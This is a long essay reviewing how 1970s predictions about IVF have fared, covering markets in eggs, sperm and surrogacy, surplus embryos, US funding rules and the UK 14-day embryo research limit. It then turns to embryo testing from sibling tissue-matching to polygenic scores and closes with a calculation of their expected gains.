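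Kass's most perceptive warning concerned the reasons people would give for permitting IVF. His "wedge argument" was mainly a logical slippery slope, in which the principle used to justify the first step could also justify later ones. Giving a married couple a child from their own bodies would justify IVF but not surrogacy, whereas relieving involuntary childlessness would also justify surrogacy, donation and treatment outside marriage. American practice followed the broader reason. The New Atlantis lists 14 states that require insurers to cover IVF, and some of them include single people and same-sex couples. Kass identified the choice that led to this wider access, which many people regard as a gain in fairness but he would have counted against IVF.

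### The replacement of natural conception

In June 1972, the American Medical Association's journal published an editorial on genetic engineering in the same issue as the first part of Ramsey's article. The editorial described a sequence that began with artificial insemination, continued through artificial fertilisation and implantation to gestation wholly outside the body, and ended with the "biological manufacture" of people to specification. Ramsey thought the sequence was well under way. In the closing pages of his testimony, reproduced by Mars Hill Audio, he called the womb "a half-way technology". He argued that embryos had survived for two weeks in a dish and that a fetus might survive outside the womb at 20 to 24 weeks, which left "only about 18 to 22 weeks" that still required a womb.

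Ramsey's starting point was doubtful even then. The ethicist LeRoy Walters surveyed the field for the same board and wrote that nobody had reported growing a human embryo past the blastocyst stage, at around five days. Researchers did not grow one for close to two weeks until 2016. Doctors can now sometimes save babies born at about 22 weeks, so nearly all of Ramsey's gap remains. His endpoint is still infeasible, and we cannot tell from the record whether people would want it.

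IVF has grown enormously, but almost everyone who can conceive without a clinic still does. *How many infants have been born with the help of assisted reproductive technology?* (Adamson, Creighton and colleagues, 2025) estimated that between 10 and 13 million children were born through assisted reproduction from 1978 to 2018. ARC Fertility, which Adamson founded, puts the total at about 15 million by 2024. An IVF baby is now born every 35 seconds, according to *Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million* (Lyne, 2025). That comes to about 900,000 a year, or roughly 0.7 per cent of the world's births. In the US the share is 2.1 per cent, according to official data cited in Baylor College of Medicine's *Frequently Asked Questions About Infertility*.

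Watson's forecast was better on timing. In 1971 he expected that handling human eggs in the laboratory would become general medical practice in many major countries within ten to twenty years, and it had by the late 1980s. He also thought conditions would then be ripe for human cloning, but cloning did not follow.

### Eggs, sperm and wombs for sale

The early predictions about third parties and payment were the most accurate. In March 1972 the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin listed in The New York Times Magazine what IVF might make possible. Doctors could diagnose disease in embryos or choose their sex, a woman could carry a pregnancy conceived with another woman's egg, and a couple could pay a woman for the use of her uterus. He also feared cloning. After Edwards won the Nobel Prize in 2010, Ronald Bailey reviewed the list in Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee* and found that everything on it except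 cloning had become available. Kass wrote in 1979 that companies might store embryos commercially, and Ramsey warned of "wombs-for-hire".

A large trade did develop, especially in the US. Reidy (2010) quotes the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat on customers who could buy eggs from an Ivy League undergraduate or sperm from a tall, athletic Dane, while the seller stayed anonymous. *From mouse embryo assay to bovine embryo assay* collects consultants' estimates of the worldwide market for assisted reproduction, which range from $21 billion to almost $35 billion. That range is too wide to show much more than that the business is big, and the figures also include treatment of couples using their own eggs and sperm.

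Some of this predated IVF. Kass observed that commercial sperm banks were already prospering and that a woman in Michigan had served as a surrogate through artificial insemination. By 1976 as many as 500,000 American children had been conceived with donor sperm, according to Bailey. IVF made egg donation possible, which created a new market. It also let a surrogate carry a child to whom she had no genetic tie, which made the existing surrogacy market much more attractive to buyers.

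The predicted trade developed where governments let people pay for it, but IVF did not bring it everywhere. Britain allows surrogacy but not as a commercial business, and it limits what donors may receive. MIT Technology Review's *Reshaping the Human Species* (2012) noted that Germany and Norway banned egg donation, and that France and Italy refused IVF to single women and gay couples. Norway has since permitted egg donation, and France has opened IVF to single women and lesbian couples, but neither change brought in an American-style market.

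People still disagree about whether commercial surrogacy is as harmful as critics expected. Kass argued that anyone who objects to paying surrogates must already believe that bearing another couple's child is degrading, since otherwise there would be nothing wrong with earning a living from it. But someone can think surrogacy honourable and still object to payment because they worry it will push poor women into accepting medical risks.

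### Embryos left over

Ramsey wrote in 1972 that an IVF doctor "must be willing to discard mishaps". Opponents had the same fear in 1980, when the first American IVF clinic was about to open in Norfolk, Virginia. They expected its doctors to fertilise many eggs and throw away the extras. Goodman wrote that "this fear seems largely unwarranted", as quoted in First Things' *Ellen Goodman's 1980 IVF Predictions*, but she wanted people to watch the technology and be "ready to say no".

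She was wrong about the extra embryos. A survey by the RAND Corporation and the US Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology counted about 400,000 frozen embryos in American clinics in 2002. *Comparative analysis of ethical standards for the utilization of Assisted Reproductive Technologies in Brazil* reports that Brazil had 284,210 in 2022. Clinics keep most frozen embryos because patients may still want them, so the number abandoned is smaller than these totals. But clinics routinely discard embryos that patients no longer need or that fail a test, as the protesters had predicted.

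Walters's 1979 survey suggested that doctors could avoid most surplus embryos by freezing the unused eggs and fertilising one at a time. Egg freezing did not work well enough then, but it has since become routine. Clinics still usually fertilise all the suitable eggs from a cycle, because many embryos fail to develop and a larger batch gives the patient a better chance. The surplus therefore persists mainly because patients and doctors prefer it to slower, less certain treatment. Since 1986, Louisiana, unlike other US states, has prohibited the destruction of embryos that are still developing.

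Kass did not regard the surplus of embryos as a serious wrong in itself. He noted that more than half of naturally conceived embryos fail to implant or are lost soon afterwards, and he thought that leaving spare IVF embryos to die showed them no disrespect. But he opposed experimenting on spare embryos or creating embryos for research. For those who believe that an embryo has the moral standing of a child, the surplus is the worst outcome on the list.

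### Public opinion

Watson told a congressional committee in 1974 that after a successful embryo transfer "All hell will break loose, politically and morally, all over the world" (The Atlantic, quoted in Khan, *Technology that brought down civilization*).

At first, the polls gave him some support. In 1969, a Harris poll found that most Americans thought making test-tube babies was "against God's will", according to Bailey's article. One month after Louise Brown's birth, Gallup found that 60 per cent approved of IVF and that more than half would consider using it if they were infertile. In May 2024, 82 per cent told Gallup that it was morally acceptable, according to the Star Tribune's *The world isn't ready for what comes after IVF* (2024). The pollsters asked a different question each time, so the results show that acceptance grew but not by how much.

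When the 1978 poll was taken, nobody had evidence about the long-term health of IVF children or the effects on families. The public had seen one healthy baby with happy parents. Kass had warned scientists in 1971 that if the first child were a "monster", society would respond with sweeping controls. Opinion could have swung just as far against IVF on equally thin evidence.

Public acceptance of IVF has since come to influence politics. In February 2024 Alabama's Supreme Court held that IVF embryos counted as children under the state's wrongful death law. Within weeks, the state's Republican government passed a law protecting clinics from liability. Volokh's point about interest groups applies here, because by 2024 many voters had children, grandchildren or friends conceived through IVF, and none had in 1969.

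### How Washington came to pay for none of it

American policy diverged from public opinion. In 1975 HEW adopted a rule that it would not fund research on human IVF until an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed the proposal. It did not convene a board until 1978, so for three years there was a de facto moratorium on funding.

The test case was a proposal from Pierre Soupart, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, to check embryos conceived in the laboratory for chromosomal damage. Scientific reviewers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had endorsed it. In May 1979 the board concluded that such research was ethically acceptable under certain conditions and that the department could support it. The department did not act on this advice. It let the board lapse in 1980 without replacing it, but the rule requiring the board's review stayed in force, so researchers could not get the approval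 they needed. Soupart died in 1981 without receiving his grant.

Congress removed the requirement in 1993. An NIH panel then recommended federal funding for some embryo research, but in December 1994 President Clinton ruled out federal money for creating embryos for research. In January 1996 Congress went further and passed the Dickey-Wicker amendment, a funding rider named after Republican representatives Jay Dickey and Roger Wicker. It forbids federal health spending on research that creates human embryos, destroys them or knowingly exposes them to serious risk. Congress has renewed it every year since. The amendment covers only federal money, so private clinics and laboratories can do this work where state law allows.

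Critics of this policy often say it drove IVF into lightly regulated private clinics. Kass discussed that argument in 1979, before the outcome was known. Supporters of funding had told the board that if the government stayed out, control would pass to "profit hungry" and reckless private operators. Kass replied that rules attached to federal grants would not apply to privately funded work anyway. He expected medical ethics, malpractice suits and the profession's interest in avoiding scandal to restrain clinics.

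Events partly support the critics. *What It Means to Be Human* (Snead 2024) recounts that the Norfolk clinic opened without federal research money and produced the first American IVF baby, Elizabeth Carr, in 1981. *The New Abortion*, a law review article, still describes American IVF as mostly unregulated, although a 1992 federal law requires clinics to report their success rates. Kass's faith in the profession was only partly justified, because professional guidelines reduced the number of embryos that doctors transferred only after many premature births.

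Britain is the better test, because it too began by withholding public money. The Medical Research Council refused to fund Edwards and Steptoe in 1971, and they relied largely on private support. Many British patients still pay for their own treatment, but the licensing rules in the 1990 Act cover both private and public treatment. So the absence of public funding does not by itself produce weak regulation. The US lacked a statute, and the conflict over abortion made both a statute and public funding hard to obtain. Refusing funding also deprived the US government of its easiest way to influence early practice, and it blocked research like Soupart's, which might have answered the safety question Kass raised in 1971.

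### Three verdicts

Looking back in 2003, Henig judged that the critics had been wrong about families and "soulless babies", but found "more than a kernel of truth" in the slippery-slope argument. Embryo testing, cloning research and other later steps would have been impossible without the ability to fertilise eggs in a dish. IVF therefore meets the test of whether the first step raised the probability of later ones, which would otherwise have been close to zero. This does not settle whether the later steps were bad, or whether avoiding them would have justified giving up more than ten million births.

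Douthat is harsher, complaining in a 2011 passage reproduced in *The liberal camp* that liberals always promise to draw a line tomorrow, "But tomorrow never comes." Goodman fits that description well. After she endorsed embryonic stem cell research, a critic reminded her of the 1980 column, and she answered, "My lines have changed." But Britain is a counterexample, since Parliament drew several lines in 1990 and enforced them. In a 2012 column discussed in First Things' *Sometimes You Ought to Panic When You're Sliding Down the Slippery Slope*, Douthat argued that the slide had happened and that Americans had not minded because it turned out to be comfortable.

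He has a strong case on surplus embryos. In 1980 Goodman reassured readers that discarding them was unlikely, rather than defending it. The protesters' warning came true by the standard she used then, though the outcome was acceptable by her later one. His case is weaker on the family, where critics predicted harms that researchers could look for and mostly did not find.

R. Alta Charo, an American law professor, draws the opposite lesson in *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad (Germline Editing) Wolf?* (2020), which lists forecasts of social harm that failed. Amniocentesis did not increase the stigma of Down syndrome, and people with the condition have become more integrated in schools and workplaces. Most women ignored the "genius sperm bank" and chose donors who resembled their partners. She finds no evidence that IVF led parents to see their children as commodities. She concludes that policymakers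 should learn from these failures before acting on similar predictions about gene editing.

Charo's examples are fair, but Gaylin's list gives the opposite impression because the two sets of forecasts were about different things. Gaylin described services that IVF would make possible and that some people would want to buy. Most of the failed forecasts Charo cites were about how people would see their children or neighbours. Douthat can reply that a market in eggs is commodification regardless of how the parents feel, and by that definition he is right. But the critics of the 1970s also expected the children to suffer from it, and so far the evidence is against them.

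## The 14-day limit on embryo research

Parliament set a 14-day limit on embryo research in 1990 and has not changed it, contrary to Douthat's complaint that liberals always put off drawing a line. Anyone who grows a human embryo in a British laboratory for longer can go to prison. Opponents predicted that Parliament would extend the limit once people had accepted the research. That prediction could not be properly tested for 26 years, because no laboratory could keep an embryo alive long enough. Now laboratories can, and in December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent British advisory body, recommended raising the limit to 30 days.

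### Why fourteen days

The 14-day limit first appeared in official advice in the United States in 1979, when the Ethics Advisory Board found research on IVF acceptable under certain conditions. One condition was that no researcher should keep an embryo in the laboratory beyond the stage at which implantation is normally complete, which the board put at 14 days. The limit never gained legal force in the United States.

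Britain's version of the limit came from a committee that the government appointed in 1982 under Mary Warnock, an Oxford philosopher. A ten-year search recovered most of the committee's missing files in 2016, and Franklin used them in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* to reconstruct how the committee worked. The committee's main difficulty was abortion. Anti-abortion groups had grown through the 1970s and saw the regulation of IVF as a chance to overturn the Abortion Act of 1967. In the autumn of 1982, nobody knew whether most of the public, or most of Parliament, would support any research on embryos.

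The committee asked how it was right to treat an embryo and avoided the question of when life or personhood begins. It concluded that the embryo deserved some legal protection, but not absolute protection, so the committee needed a time limit for research. Witnesses proposed several limits. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days, when the nervous system starts to form, while the British Medical Association preferred 14.

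Anne McLaren, the committee's developmental biologist, drew its attention to the primitive streak. Until the streak appears, an embryo can still split into identical twins, but after that there is normally one individual. The streak also comes before any working nervous system, so a limit there leaves a wide margin before an embryo could feel pain. According to a briefing from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, the committee cited both reasons but was clear that an embryo does not suddenly acquire moral status on day 14. It wanted some research to go ahead under a rule that people with very different views could tolerate.

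Warnock wanted the rule to specify a number of days because everyone can count to fourteen. Embryos develop at different speeds, so a rule based only on the primitive streak would require an expert to examine each one, and experts might disagree about what they saw. Anyone can check a count of days against the laboratory's records. Three of the committee's sixteen members still dissented, opposing all embryo research.

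### From a near ban to the 1990 Act

Parliament was hostile to embryo research at first. In February 1985, seven months after the Warnock report came out, MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have ended it. The bill would have allowed doctors to create or keep an embryo only to help a particular woman have a child. Powell's opponents used procedural delays until the bill ran out of time.

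Supporters of embryo research strengthened their case over the next five years. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body, which inspected laboratories and applied the 14-day limit although no law required it. A new campaign group, Progress, argued that the research would help infertile couples and families with genetic disease. The Hammersmith team's first pregnancies then gave MPs an example of such help. In April 1990 the government gave MPs a free vote on whether to ban embryo research or allow it up to 14 days, and they voted 364 to 193 to allow it.

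The limit cannot explain this reversal by itself, since the Warnock report had already proposed it when MPs backed Powell. By the time of the reversal, there was new medical evidence and experience of a working licensing system. But the limit let hesitant MPs support research without leaving it unrestricted. Franklin describes the result as a pragmatic social contract: scientists may continue controversial work if they accept close surveillance and the threat of criminal penalties. She thinks British law has lasted partly because, unlike Germany's, it does not rest on an absolute ethical principle.

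### What a licence requires

The 1990 Act makes it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence from the HFEA. Each research project needs its own licence, which lasts at most three years. Applicants must show that the project serves a purpose listed in the Act, such as understanding infertility, miscarriage or serious disease, and that it requires human embryos. They must also have approval from a research ethics committee and the consent of the people whose eggs and sperm made the embryos. They may not transfer a research embryo to a womb.

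HFEA inspectors visit the laboratory and report to a licence committee, which decides on the licence. The laboratory names one person who is legally responsible for the work, and it needs a written procedure for stopping each culture before the 14-day limit. It also records what happens to every embryo. In a 2024 speech, *HFEA Chief Executive, Peter Thompson, on the special status of the embryo*, Thompson described the principle that "every embryo counts and, in turn, must be accounted for."

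The limit combines Warnock's 14 days with McLaren's landmark, the primitive streak. No licence can authorise anyone to keep an embryo after the streak has appeared, and the Act treats it as having appeared by the end of the fourteenth day, whether or not it has. Time in frozen storage, which the law now allows for up to 55 years, does not count. Breaking the limit carries up to ten years in prison, a fine or both, compared with a maximum of two years in prison for unlicensed work that the HFEA could have approved.

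The HFEA therefore has no power to make exceptions, and scientists who want more time have to persuade Parliament. Thompson confirmed that Parliament would have to remove or rewrite the reference to the primitive streak as well as extend the limit (BioNews, 2024).

### The limit becomes reachable

When Parliament passed the Act, laboratories could keep an embryo alive for only five or six days, more than a week short of the limit. In 2016, teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University in New York grew embryos for 12 to 13 days. The embryos attached to the dish and continued organising their tissues without contact with a womb. Both teams stopped because of the limit and destroyed the embryos.

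Calls to revise the rule followed quickly, but official bodies took longer to agree. The Nuffield Council held a workshop on the question within a year. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*, the Council's former chair, Jonathan Montgomery, wrote that the participants had found no particular reason to expect rapid progress from culturing embryos for longer, and that Parliament would want a much clearer scientific case.

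In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed embryo culture beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited work. It set no new limit, but asked for public discussion in each country and said that specialist committees might then consider individual projects where the law allowed. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and the HFEA did the same in November 2024. In July 2025 De Los Angeles and colleagues published a road map in Nature for moving to a 28-day limit.

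The Nuffield Council then completed a much larger review, which included a citizens' summit of about 110 people and conversations with groups that medical research often overlooks. In December 2026 it proposed a legal maximum of 30 days. Researchers who wanted to go past day 14 would have to justify a specific limit for their project, and the HFEA would enforce that limit as a condition of the licence. The HFEA's own plan is much the same, but adds the principle that nobody should culture an embryo for longer than the research requires.

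### The arguments over a longer limit

Supporters of a longer limit want to study the third and fourth weeks of development, which they call the black box of human development. Scientists must destroy laboratory embryos at day 14, and tissue from miscarriages and terminations becomes available only from about day 28. In between, the embryo forms the tissues from which every organ grows, the heart begins to beat, and the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes. If the tube fails to close properly, the child may have spina bifida. The Nuffield Council chose 30 days rather than 28 to give researchers more scope to study this closure and the first stages of organ formation. It also hopes the research will lead to fewer miscarriages and higher IVF success rates.

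People who want to keep the 14-day limit reply that scientists have barely begun to use the time they already have. Research on the second week has been possible only since 2016. An embryo in a dish also develops without a womb, and the longer it grows, the less certain anyone can be that it is developing normally. Thompson acknowledged the point about unfinished work but said researchers need not answer every question about the second week before studying the third, because the later stages would yield different insights.

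Anna Smajdor, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, is more suspicious of the promised benefits. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she recalls that scientists once told the public that embryonic stem cells would cure all kinds of diseases. Those promises helped win support for embryo research, and she thinks they now look exaggerated. The public hears about the benefits of a longer limit from the scientists who stand to gain most from it. Her criticism is a good reason to discount the forecasts of new treatments. It is a weaker objection to the claim that scientists would learn something about a period of development they have hardly seen, and uncertain benefits may justify licensing a few projects.

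Some moral views don't distinguish between a 14-day limit and a 28-day limit. Someone who believes that an embryo has full moral status from conception objects to research under either limit, even on day one. In Jewish thought, an important point in the embryo's development comes at 40 days, after both limits. An extension matters most to people who think that an embryo's status grows gradually, because for them two more weeks of development make the research harder to justify, and they have to weigh that against its likely benefit.

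The newer proposed limits also lack a marker like the primitive streak, which appears at about 14 days and which Warnock could cite in support of her own pragmatic limit. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *The Dutch Embryo Act at a crossroads*, the Dutch Health Council accepted that moral status alone offers no clear threshold until late in embryonic development, and it proposed 28 days as a pragmatic limit. The nearest equivalent to the streak at 28 days concerns the supply of tissue, not a change in the embryo.

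The British public seems to favour extending the limit, with conditions. The HFEA cited evidence that a majority would support an extension if regulation remained robust. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* reports that people in an earlier public dialogue also leaned towards a longer limit, but worried that changing the rules could lead to the genetic engineering of humans. The slippery-slope prediction is therefore still common, even among people who are willing to extend the limit.

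### Where the law stands

As of December 2026, the British limit is still 14 days. Parliament debated reform of the 1990 Act in June but did not change the law. In its briefing for that debate, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics urged the government to update the Act before scientific advances made more of it outdated. Ministers would have to introduce a bill, which would reopen debate on an Act that also covers donation, embryo testing and much else. PoliticsHome notes that Parliament has updated the Act only once, in 2008. MPs and peers spent much of their time then on embryos combining human and animal material, which Thompson now counts among the scientific dead ends.

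The Netherlands has moved further on a different rule. Its Embryo Act of 2002 allowed research only on embryos left over from IVF and banned creating embryos for research. Legislators at the time described the ban as temporary, and it lasted 24 years. On 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to lift it (Darroch, 2026, *Senators back plan to cultivate embryos for scientific research*). Ilse Bezaan, a senator for the far-right PVV, said there were good alternatives and warned of "a sliding scale". The Dutch 14-day limit remains in place for now, and the government wants a public dialogue in 2027 before it answers the Health Council's advice.

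Since 1990, Britain has allowed scientists to create embryos for research under the same 14-day limit, and this has not led it to extend the limit. That is some evidence against Bezaan's warning, although for most of that period nobody could keep embryos alive in the lab long enough to make use of a longer limit.

Most other countries that permit embryo research also set the limit at 14 days, some by statute, like Canada and Australia, and others by guideline, like China. Switzerland's limit is seven days, and Germany prohibits research that destroys embryos. The US has no federal statutory limit, only the funding rider and professional guidance, so a privately funded laboratory in a permissive state could culture embryos past day 14 without committing a federal crime. The stem cell society's decision in 2021 therefore mattered more in the US than in Britain, where criminal law also imposed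 the limit.

### Embryo models

Scientists may be able to study the third and fourth weeks of development without keeping an embryo past the limit. Pluripotent stem cells can turn into any tissue of the body, and under the right conditions they assemble into structures that resemble an early embryo. These structures, called stem cell-based embryo models, are made without eggs or sperm. Some copy only one part of the embryo, while others include the tissues that would form the placenta and yolk sac.

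Neither of the 14-day rule's two limits, the day count and the appearance of the primitive streak, works well for embryo models grown from stem cells. In 2023 a team led by Jacob Hanna at the Weizmann Institute in Israel grew models that resembled a 14-day embryo after about eight days in culture. Stem cells can skip the first stages of development, so counting days understates how developed a model is. The streak is also unreliable, because some models develop features of gastrulation without the tissues an embryo would need to survive. In June 2026 China Daily's *Chinese researchers develop world-first human embryo model for organ growth* (2026) reported work on a stage beyond the limit for real embryos.

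The British Act mentions embryos about 300 times, but Thompson calls its definition of an embryo vague and arguably inadequate. Embryo models currently fall outside the regulatory system, so a scientist who grows one past the equivalent of day 14 breaks no rule. A voluntary code of practice has covered the work since 2024. The Nuffield Council wants Parliament to state that models are not embryos, ban implanting them in a person or an animal, and set up a trial scheme for regulators to test different forms of oversight.

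Australia shows the risk of the opposite approach. Its legal definition of an embryo covers entities made without fertilisation if they could develop as far as the primitive streak. Regulators decided that some models met this definition and therefore fell under the licensing rules for embryos. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics says this decision effectively halted the research there. A Dutch government bill takes a middle course and would apply the 14-day limit to a model only if scientists could reasonably expect it, once past gastrulation, to have the same essential functions for further development as an ordinary embryo. Scientists could still create such models for research. The House of Representatives has passed the bill, which went to the Senate in 2026.

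Embryo models could reduce the pressure to extend the limit, because they let scientists study later stages without using embryos, but they could also increase it. Researchers can't tell how accurate a model of day 20 is unless they compare it with an embryo at day 20, so the Nuffield Council thinks models will probably never replace embryos. As the models improve, it will also become harder to explain why the law protects an embryo on day 15 but not a structure that closely resembles it. People could use that inconsistency to argue for restricting models as easily as for relaxing the rule on embryos.

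### Scoring the prediction

Opponents of the research predicted that the limit would be extended and, at the extreme, that society would move on from embryos to fetuses and then babies. The extreme prediction has not come true anywhere, and none of the official proposals moves in that direction. Britain has not extended the limit either, 36 years after Parliament set it. But the regulator and the country's best-known bioethics body now both want to roughly double it, so the modest prediction could still come true within a few years.

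The limit's 36-year history also overstates how well it has worked. Until 2016 researchers could not keep embryos alive to day 14, so the limit held nobody back. Smajdor, in the Science Media Centre's collection, suggests that it may never have been a moral constraint, only a signal that some things were off limits to scientists who could not do them anyway. Since 2016 the limit has blocked research. Two teams destroyed embryos that they could probably have kept alive, and others have designed their experiments around day 14. The prediction has therefore had a fair test for only about ten years, and the limit has held so far.

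Whether an extension would vindicate the critics depends on why it happened. The calls for change began when the limit became reachable. That timing looks suspicious, but nobody had a reason to argue about the third week before anyone could study it. The Nuffield Council's change of position is more informative. Its 2017 workshop, held after the two teams had published, still found no strong case for extending the limit. The council changed its position only after nine more years and a long public consultation, which is slower than a slippery slope would suggest.

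The HFEA's reasoning gives the critics better evidence. Thompson listed among its grounds for a 28-day limit the view that, since embryo research was already lawful, it was ethical to get the most research value out of every precious embryo. The legality of embryo research had become part of the case for extending it, as the critics said it would. The same argument would support extending the limit past 28 days, for as long as researchers could keep embryos alive.

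The argument for extending the limit to study the "black box" of embryo development applies only until about day 28, when researchers can begin to study donated tissue instead. Kass had noticed that the reason people gave for the first step in IVF also determined how far it led. If Parliament extends the limit to close a gap in knowledge, it can explain why it stopped where it did. But that explanation may weaken, because donated tissue is scarce and scientists may come to say that it is no substitute for a living embryo.

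## Embryo testing, from fatal diseases to polygenic scores

The 1990 Act that set the 14-day limit also allowed clinics to test embryos before transfer. Critics predicted that the tests would spread from fatal childhood diseases to ordinary traits. In 1986, before any clinic offered embryo testing, Jacques Testart, the biologist behind France's first IVF birth, announced that he would do no research leading to it. He later argued that testing embryos removes a restraint. When a test during pregnancy finds a genetic condition, abortion is the only way to avoid the birth, so most people reserve that choice for serious conditions. But a couple who already have to choose among several embryos can act on even a slight preference.

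*Designer babies* (Nerlich, 2014) collected later forecasts from both sides. In 2000 the American geneticist Lee Silver expected that the rich would buy genetic advantages, that the gap between rich and poor would widen, and that the result would be worse than *Brave New World*. Many British broadsheet journalists thought that IVF and testing were so exhausting that few people would use them without an extreme medical reason. In 2014 Robert Winston, who had led the Hammersmith team, also warned that the rich might alter their children's appearance and ability. Allan Pacey, then chair of the British Fertility Society, replied that most infertile couples were "desperate for a baby, rather than a specific type of baby".

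### Testing an embryo to help a sibling

The first tests, in 1990, helped families avoid having a child with a severe sex-linked disease. By 1992 the Hammersmith team could look for the cystic fibrosis mutation itself. Both tests were done for the health of the child who would be born.

That changed with Adam Nash, who was born in the United States on 29 August 2000. His sister Molly had Fanconi anaemia, a rare inherited disease, and would probably have died before the age of ten without a transplant. Her parents used IVF and embryo testing to find an embryo that was free of the disease and matched Molly's tissue. The tissue match, which was only for Molly's benefit, allowed doctors to give her a transplant of blood collected from Adam's umbilical cord at birth.

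Britain faced the same question a year later. Zain Hashmi, a small boy in Leeds, had beta thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease. In December 2001 the HFEA agreed in principle that a clinic could test embryos for both the disease and a tissue match. In August 2002 it refused the Whitaker family, whose son Charlie had Diamond-Blackfan anaemia. His case was not inherited, so a new baby would have been at no special risk. The HFEA reasoned that the biopsy would expose the embryo to a possible hazard without benefiting it. The Whitakers went to a clinic in Chicago, and their matched son was born in 2003.

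In July 2004 the HFEA reversed its policy and allowed tissue matching on its own, a good example of a slide through precedent. For two years the regulator had treated two families differently, though both wanted the same thing for equally sick children. That distinction was hard to defend because there was little evidence that the biopsy harmed children, and any couple who could afford the flight could get the test in America.

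Meanwhile the campaigner Josephine Quintavalle had challenged the Hashmi decision in court. The House of Lords ruled for the HFEA in April 2005, holding that the 1990 Act let the regulator decide what made an embryo suitable for a particular woman. Lord Brown, one of the judges, accepted that on this reading the HFEA could in theory license selection for purely social reasons, but he thought Parliament would surely step in if the HFEA tried. In 2008 Parliament replaced the open wording with a list of permitted purposes. The list includes tissue matching for a sibling with a serious condition but excludes matching to obtain a whole organ.

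Parliament therefore accepted the wider use of embryo testing and closed the gap that would have let testing expand further. Critics had reasonably feared that parents would treat such children as spare parts, but the procedure is rare, and the restriction to tissue rules out the worst case.

### From certain disease to probable disease

In May 2006 the HFEA agreed to consider tests for inherited cancers such as those linked to the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes. Most women who inherit a faulty BRCA1 gene develop breast cancer, but some never do. The disease normally appears in adulthood, and a woman who knows her risk can have frequent scans or preventive surgery. The HFEA still judged the condition serious enough to test for. The first British baby screened as an embryo for a BRCA1 mutation was born in January 2009.

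This may have been the most important expansion of embryo testing, because clinics could now reject an embryo over an illness that might never develop. Once a regulator allows testing for a 70 per cent risk, it has to explain why a 40 per cent risk is not enough, a difficulty Evans called continuity vagueness.

By December 2025, the British list had grown to more than 1,900 conditions, some of them extremely rare, according to *HFEA Chair, Julia Chain, on what genomics mean for fertility treatment*. A committee meets every month to consider more. Its chair, Frances Flinter, told colleagues that clinics once used the test only for the more common genetic disorders, such as Huntington's disease and cystic fibrosis, but that genomics now makes it possible to diagnose more complex ones. She also thought that more couples were finding out before treatment that they carried a mutation, according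 to HFEA's *Minutes of Authority meeting* (2025).

The list has grown to 1,900 entries mostly by adding severe single-gene diseases. Thousands of these diseases exist, and adding another does not bring the list closer to including traits like height or intelligence, so most of this growth is not evidence of a slippery slope. Approving tests for BRCA mutations was a different kind of step because it lowered the certainty of disease that the committee required.

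American clinics needed no such approval. In 2006 the Genetics and Public Policy Center, a research group at Johns Hopkins University, asked all 415 IVF clinics it could identify about embryo testing, and a little under half replied. Of those, 74 per cent offered it. Among the clinics that did, 28 per cent had used it to avoid a disease that begins in adulthood, and 42 per cent had let parents choose a child's sex for non-medical reasons. Three per cent had helped parents select an embryo with a disability, as some deaf couples wished to do. British law has expressly forbidden this since the 2008 reform, which stops clinics from preferring an embryo with a serious abnormality over one without. Clinics that replied to the survey may differ from those that did not, and the figures count clinics rather than patients. Still, a sizeable share of American clinics had moved beyond childhood disease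 within sixteen years of the first births.

### The arithmetic of choosing by score

The first reported birth after embryo selection by polygenic score was in the United States in 2020. The company Genomic Prediction had ranked the parents' embryos by their risk of common diseases. Such diseases depend on a great many DNA variants, as do height and intelligence. A single variant that increases height adds only 0.1 to 1 millimetre per copy (Porneso, 2026, *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*).

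A short formula shows how much parents can gain by picking the embryo with the highest score. Let σ be the trait's standard deviation, a measure of its spread (15 points for IQ). Let R be the correlation between the score and the trait, so R² is the share of the trait's variance that the score accounts for. Across a population, the score's predictions have a standard deviation of σ × R.

Embryos from one couple vary less than that. Half of the score's variance comes from the average of the two parents' scores, which all their embryos share. Only the other half differs between embryos, as Klausner, Revital and colleagues (2026), in *PEStimate*, set out in their model of embryo screening. Halving the variance divides the standard deviation by √2. Finally, let E(n) be the expected maximum of n random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The expected gain over an embryo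 picked at random is then:

gain ≈ σ × R × E(n) / √2

For five embryos, E(n) is about 1.16. If the score explains 5 per cent of the variance in IQ, R is the square root of 0.05, or about 0.224, and the gain is 15 × 0.224 × 1.16 / 1.41, or about 2.8 points. The same calculation gives these results for other cases:

| Embryos | Gain in IQ points if R² = 0.05 | If R² = 0.10 | If R² = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
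| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 8.9 |

Extra embryos soon stop helping much. Choosing among ten embryos instead of five increases the gain from selection by about a third, and doubling the gain from five would take about sixty embryos. More predictive polygenic scores help more, although the gain rises only with the square root of the variance they explain.

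Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, reached similar figures by simulating embryos from the genomes of real people. They estimated that choosing among five embryos with the scores of the time would add an average of about 2.5 IQ points or 2.5 centimetres of height. The formula gives the same results if the scores explained about 4 per cent of the variance in IQ and 26 per cent in height.

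These are averages, and a single family could easily see no benefit. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, two children of the same parents differ by 12 points on average, so a gain of 2.8 points would be too small to notice in any one child. The team also looked at 28 large families whose children had grown up. The child with the highest polygenic score for height was the tallest in only seven of them, and in five that child was shorter than the family's average, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*.

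### Why the real gain is usually smaller

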